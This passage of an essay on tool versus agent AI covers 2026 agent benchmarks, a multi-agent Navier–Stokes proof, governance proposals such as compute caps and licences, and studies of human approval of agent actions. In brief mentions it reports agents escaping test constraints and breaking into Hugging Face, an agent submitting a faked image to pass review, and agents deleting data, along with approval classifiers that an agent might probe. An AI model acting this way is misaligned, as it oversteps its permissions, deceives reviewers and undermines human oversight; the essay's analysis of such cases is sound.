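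The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole freelance projects taken from real work, such as designing a ring, making a video or building a web application. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) counts a project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. According to Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose more than sixfold, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Agents still failed at more than four projects in five, but newer models have come out since July.

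### Ten thousand agents and a proof

In September 2026, about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, a much harder task than a freelance project (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). They proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Another model then spent 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every logical step.

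The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, or about eight and a half a second. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 7,500 hours to read them, so nobody could have approved every step. People steered the work at a higher level by choosing the problems and telling separate groups of agents to try to prove or disprove that fluids always flow smoothly. About 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

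People who used AI more like a tool were working on similar questions at the same time. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked for almost a year, using AI heavily, before a breakthrough in August. By early September they had solved the Euler problem with an outside force.

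The gap between a year and 50 hours isn't a fair measure of what autonomy adds. OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model and began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two such problems, which was a useful hint. Buckmaster has also questioned whether the model learned from the pair's sessions with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from those sessions helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the agents in the "millions of dollars".

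### Does success in mathematics justify open-ended delegation?

A proof is unusually safe to delegate because its quality doesn't depend on how the agents found it. Mathematicians have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, and the software can check the rest. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) attributes mathematicians' confidence in the result to that check. Machine review also avoids most of the delay that Amdahl's law predicts when people do the checking. The software took 17 hours, whereas people might have needed months to check a proof this difficult.

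Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts checkable proofs of this kind with the break-ins by agents during security tests. But software could also check the answers in ExploitGym, and that did not protect Hugging Face. Checking an agent's output catches wrong answers, but not the harm the agent does while finding a right one. OpenAI's mathematical agents worked in isolation, under monitoring, with a stored copy of the internet, and those limits protected outsiders in a way that checking proofs in Lean could not.

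In terms of who decides and acts, the 10,000 agents together worked much like an oracle. They chose their own methods, but only inside a closed system, and they produced a document for people to read. This fits Branwen's view that agents are better than tools at finding answers. It also suggests that people can have many of the benefits of agents without letting them act on the world.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. The Remote Labor Index relies on human judges because software could not replace them. In a Chinese-language report on the index, iFeng Tech (2026) writes that AI judges overrated the success of one newer model nearly threefold and that of another about two and a half times. In one project, an agent submitted a fake image of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model, so a company that let AI approve such work would have paid for the fake.

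Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) replies that AI is improving quickly at both kinds of task, and that its performance on open-ended tasks is only a couple of years behind. Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree and that skills learned on easily verified tasks carry over to others.

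Todd may be right about agents' abilities, but that doesn't settle whether to delegate to them. Suppose an agent becomes excellent at choosing a company's strategy, but nobody can tell a good strategy from a bad one for five years. The company would have to trust the agent for those five years, and its good record on mathematics would be little evidence that it was pursuing the right goal. The results of 2026 strongly support delegation where a machine can check the answer and the agents can't affect anyone else while they look for it. They give much weaker support to delegating an open-ended job in the outside world.

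### Who was right about tools and agents?

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the mental work that people can, was possible in the form of a tool. He argued that this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Yudkowsky replied that such a tool would be hard to build, and that it was not obvious that people would or should develop AGI this way. Branwen's essay followed in 2016. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked how accurate these forecasts had been.

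One reader gave Karnofsky credit for partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Branwen's forecast was proving more accurate because people were rushing to build agents. At that point, the evidence for Branwen's forecast was mostly what people were trying to build. The most general AI systems were still chatbots, which answered questions and left any action to their users.

| Forecast | How it looked in 2023 | How it looks in late 2026 |
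|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: expect general AI to be a tool | Good, since chatbots mostly gave advice | Right about what came first, wrong about what companies would do next |
| Yudkowsky: a tool is hard to build and not the obvious path | Too cautious about the path | Better, since companies did not stop at tools and chatbots still can't fully explain their answers |
| Branwen: agents will outcompete tools | Unproven | Right about the direction, though many companies still keep human review |
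| Branwen: agents will be more intelligent | Doubtful, since predicting text had produced the most general systems | Stronger, especially in mathematics |

Another reader suggested in 2023 that, with some caveats, getting a chatbot-based agent to do what its user wanted was about as hard as asking for it in plain English. That was fair for short, simple requests, but agents in 2026 have overstepped even when they understood what the user wanted.

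Companies now sell the same model as both a tool and an agent, which the early forecasts treated as rival designs. Someone who uses the model only for advice still gets most of what it learned from training as an agent, so choosing a tool sacrifices less intelligence than Branwen predicted. But that person can't let the model try things, see what fails and try again thousands of times, which is how the agents found their proof. The choice also gives less lasting protection than Karnofsky had in mind, because the owner can turn the model back into an agent whenever the extra speed seems worth it.

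## What rules could keep AI in the role of a tool?

Owners can easily turn a tool into an agent, so rules to keep AI a tool would have to bind owners. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes several. He wants governments to stop companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, at least until someone can guarantee control over it, but most other AI would stay legal. His later essay "Control Inversion" argues that nobody could guarantee that control on the present course.

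Aguirre calls a system strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or consequential actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the things it does best.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
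|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Driverless car | Strong | Weak | Depends how well it drives |
| Leading coding agent of 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The last row goes beyond Aguirre's own examples, but it is hard to see which property the agents that broke into Hugging Face lacked.

Aguirre defines tool AI as anything that lacks at least one of the three properties, which is much broader than Karnofsky's idea of a tool. A driverless car counts as a tool because it can only drive, even though it chooses and carries out every turn. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are safe. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and a full AGI to a pet tiger.

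### Caps, liability and licences

Aguirre's first two measures limit computing power, which officials can measure far more easily than intelligence. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Developers would have to report any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. No model could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total or run faster than 10²⁰ a second. A computer running at the speed limit would reach the total in about 116 days.

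The total includes every computation that could have changed the model's output, so the total for a small model trained on a larger model's answers includes the larger model's total. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem would share one total because they exchanged messages.

Only a few companies make the chips that large AI systems need, so Aguirre proposes building enforcement into the chips. A chip could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its permission. It could also prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a coded message. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the sender.

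His third measure is liability. Someone harmed by a product often has to prove that its maker was at fault, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the product works. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for systems that are strong in all three properties, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Suppose a £3 million precaution would prevent an accident that does £10 million of damage. If victims can prove fault only one time in five, the company expects to pay £2 million and saves money by skipping the precaution. Under strict liability it expects to pay £10 million, so it takes the precaution.

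A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, well below the computing caps or reliably controllable. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, and Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent harm on that scale. He instead proposes licences in five tiers to prevent it, most of which depend on a safety case, a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.

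| Tier | System | Needed before training | Needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on its use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
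| 4 | Above either computing cap | Banned unless countries agree to lift the cap | Banned unless countries agree to lift the cap |

### Better software and other countries

Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. Companies already find ways to get more out of each operation, and a cap on computing power would give them a strong reason to do so. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If large models followed that trend, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in five years, barely enough to require its developer to report it.

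Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but chips get cheaper, so a lower cap would eventually cover ordinary computers. Aguirre concedes that computing caps may stop being useful and that governments might then have to regulate capabilities directly. He sees the caps as a way to gain time.

A company could also move its training to a country without a cap. Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would ask companies to pause the largest training runs and warn other countries that the pause might end unless they did the same. Countries that can make advanced chips would then set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and restrict exports to countries that didn't join.

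One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips, so the agency would have a lot of influence at first. It would lose much of that influence if a country outside the agreement learned to make the chips itself. The plan also requires China and the United States to each decide that they don't want superintelligence. Aguirre admits that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they badly want.

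### From tool to agent in two lines

A user can get around the limit on autonomy without better software or a foreign data centre. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, sort AI systems into five levels of autonomy and give a line or two of sample code for each.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
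|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing, since the program only displays its output | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it carries out |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

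The sample code for a multi-step agent is a two-line loop that keeps running the next step until the model's output ends it. This is essentially the master program that Tallinn described in 2011. If the law allowed a model at the third level but required a licence for the fourth, anyone with access to the model could move it to the fourth in a minute by adding this loop, and a regulator would have to find the people who had done so.

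Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous. But companies now sell the same models as chatbots and as agents, so a strict reading of the definition would put nearly every leading chatbot in the third tier, while a loose reading would leave the two-line loop legal. Aguirre accepts in a note that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models with little ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either restriction would remove much of what people use chatbots for.

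Mitchell and colleagues would ban only the top level of autonomy, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They reviewed research and product claims about agents and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. They didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

The two proposals would stop different systems. A weak program that freely writes and runs its own code would break Mitchell and colleagues' rule but not Aguirre's. Aguirre would put a highly capable agent under his strictest rules even if it only chose among functions people had written, but such an agent wouldn't reach Mitchell and colleagues' top level. Their rule is simpler to apply, because an inspector can check what the software permits without measuring its intelligence. However, coding agents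 routinely write and run code, so whether the ban covers them depends on their constraints. The agents in ExploitGym escaped the constraints OpenAI had put around them. Mitchell and colleagues also call for methods of verifying that agents can't override their limits, without which the ban would have little effect.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code runs to 37 pages and should guide the development of models from 2027. Models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand, according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Any breach of the code counts as a failure, even if getting round a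 rule lets the model complete its task. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to train its models on the resulting code.

This puts human control above finishing the job, which is the right priority for cases like Kimi K3's locked files. But it regulates how agents act and doesn't confine AI to giving advice. As with Anthropic's principles, training on the code can't guarantee that a model will follow it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) instead has the company check its most advanced models for the ability to do expert-level work alone and the ability to undermine human control.

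On 30 November, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the exchange that Byrne, an MP, published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham quoted a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute said that companies were using AI to build their next models, that this seemed to be speeding up development, and that how far it would go was highly uncertain.

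*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" that Britain hopes to turn into an agreement, the Manchester Compact, when it leads the G20 in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Wiener asked for almost the same thing in 1960. The others cover openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and away from malicious users. None of the four rules out autonomous agents. An agent that worked alone for a month could satisfy the first, as long as somebody could follow what it was doing and stop it.

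The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk ones and requires transparency for others, but it doesn't limit autonomy as such either. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers of general models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is also Aguirre's reporting threshold, must assess risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't cap the amount of computation. Aguirre complains that the Act exempts military AI, is hard to enforce against American companies and doesn't treat AGI as an unacceptable risk.

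The EU's older data protection law comes closer to setting a limit. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to decisions a machine makes alone, such as refusing credit, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Both laws depend mainly on what people use a system for. A highly autonomous agent can therefore be legal for tidying files, while a much simpler program that sorts job applications needs human oversight.

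### What does approval achieve?

The most obvious way to put a person in control of an agent is to make it ask before it acts. Coding agents have worked like this for some time, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. Testing for carelessness requires planting some requests that people ought to refuse, as with the two editors. In Anthropic's tests, as reported by the software vendor Hyrax, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't fall as the session went on.

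On these figures, the reviewer who guards records worth £100,000 is much less valuable. A 50% chance of stopping the one change that would destroy them was worth £50,000. A 13.6% chance is worth £13,600 and a 5% chance £5,000, before subtracting the cost of her time.

In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default on most of its paid plans, so software approves most actions instead of the user. Anthropic has a commercial interest in favoring the classifier, since agents that stop less often get more done. The classifier also missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and an agent that kept trying variations might find more that it misses. Even so, a law requiring a person to click "approve" on every command would have made these users less safe than the classifier did.

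Independent surveys also find that people often approve agents' actions without review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, including 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who carefully read the code their agents wrote were hardly more careful about the agents' actions. Of this group, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

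People who gave their agents more freedom tended to check requests less. Knowing the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and get more tired of requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and people may misreport their own habits.

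Agents' requests for permission cause some of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session, and in 31, the requests didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

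Mitchell and colleagues argue for human control by citing a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. The people who discovered the mistake could compare the alarm with other warning systems, whereas a developer looking at one line of code usually has nothing to compare it with.

Letting people write their own rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote policies about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a person explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Based on their own interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues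 warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. According to Hyrax, users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of its plans but only about 3% of its individual requests. Part of that gap may be because plans are wrong more often, or because people have stronger opinions about them. But a plan describes what the agent is trying to do in words the user can judge, and there is only one to read. A rule could require approval for the plan and for the few steps that nobody can undo.

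A regulator could also test whether approval works by planting dangerous requests and requiring the reviewer, human or machine, to stop a set share of them. A company whose staff stopped only one in seven would fail. Other limits don't depend on anyone's attention. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses included firm boundaries, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes. At PocketOS, a backup that the agent couldn't reach would have protected the company's data even if everybody had approved the deletion.
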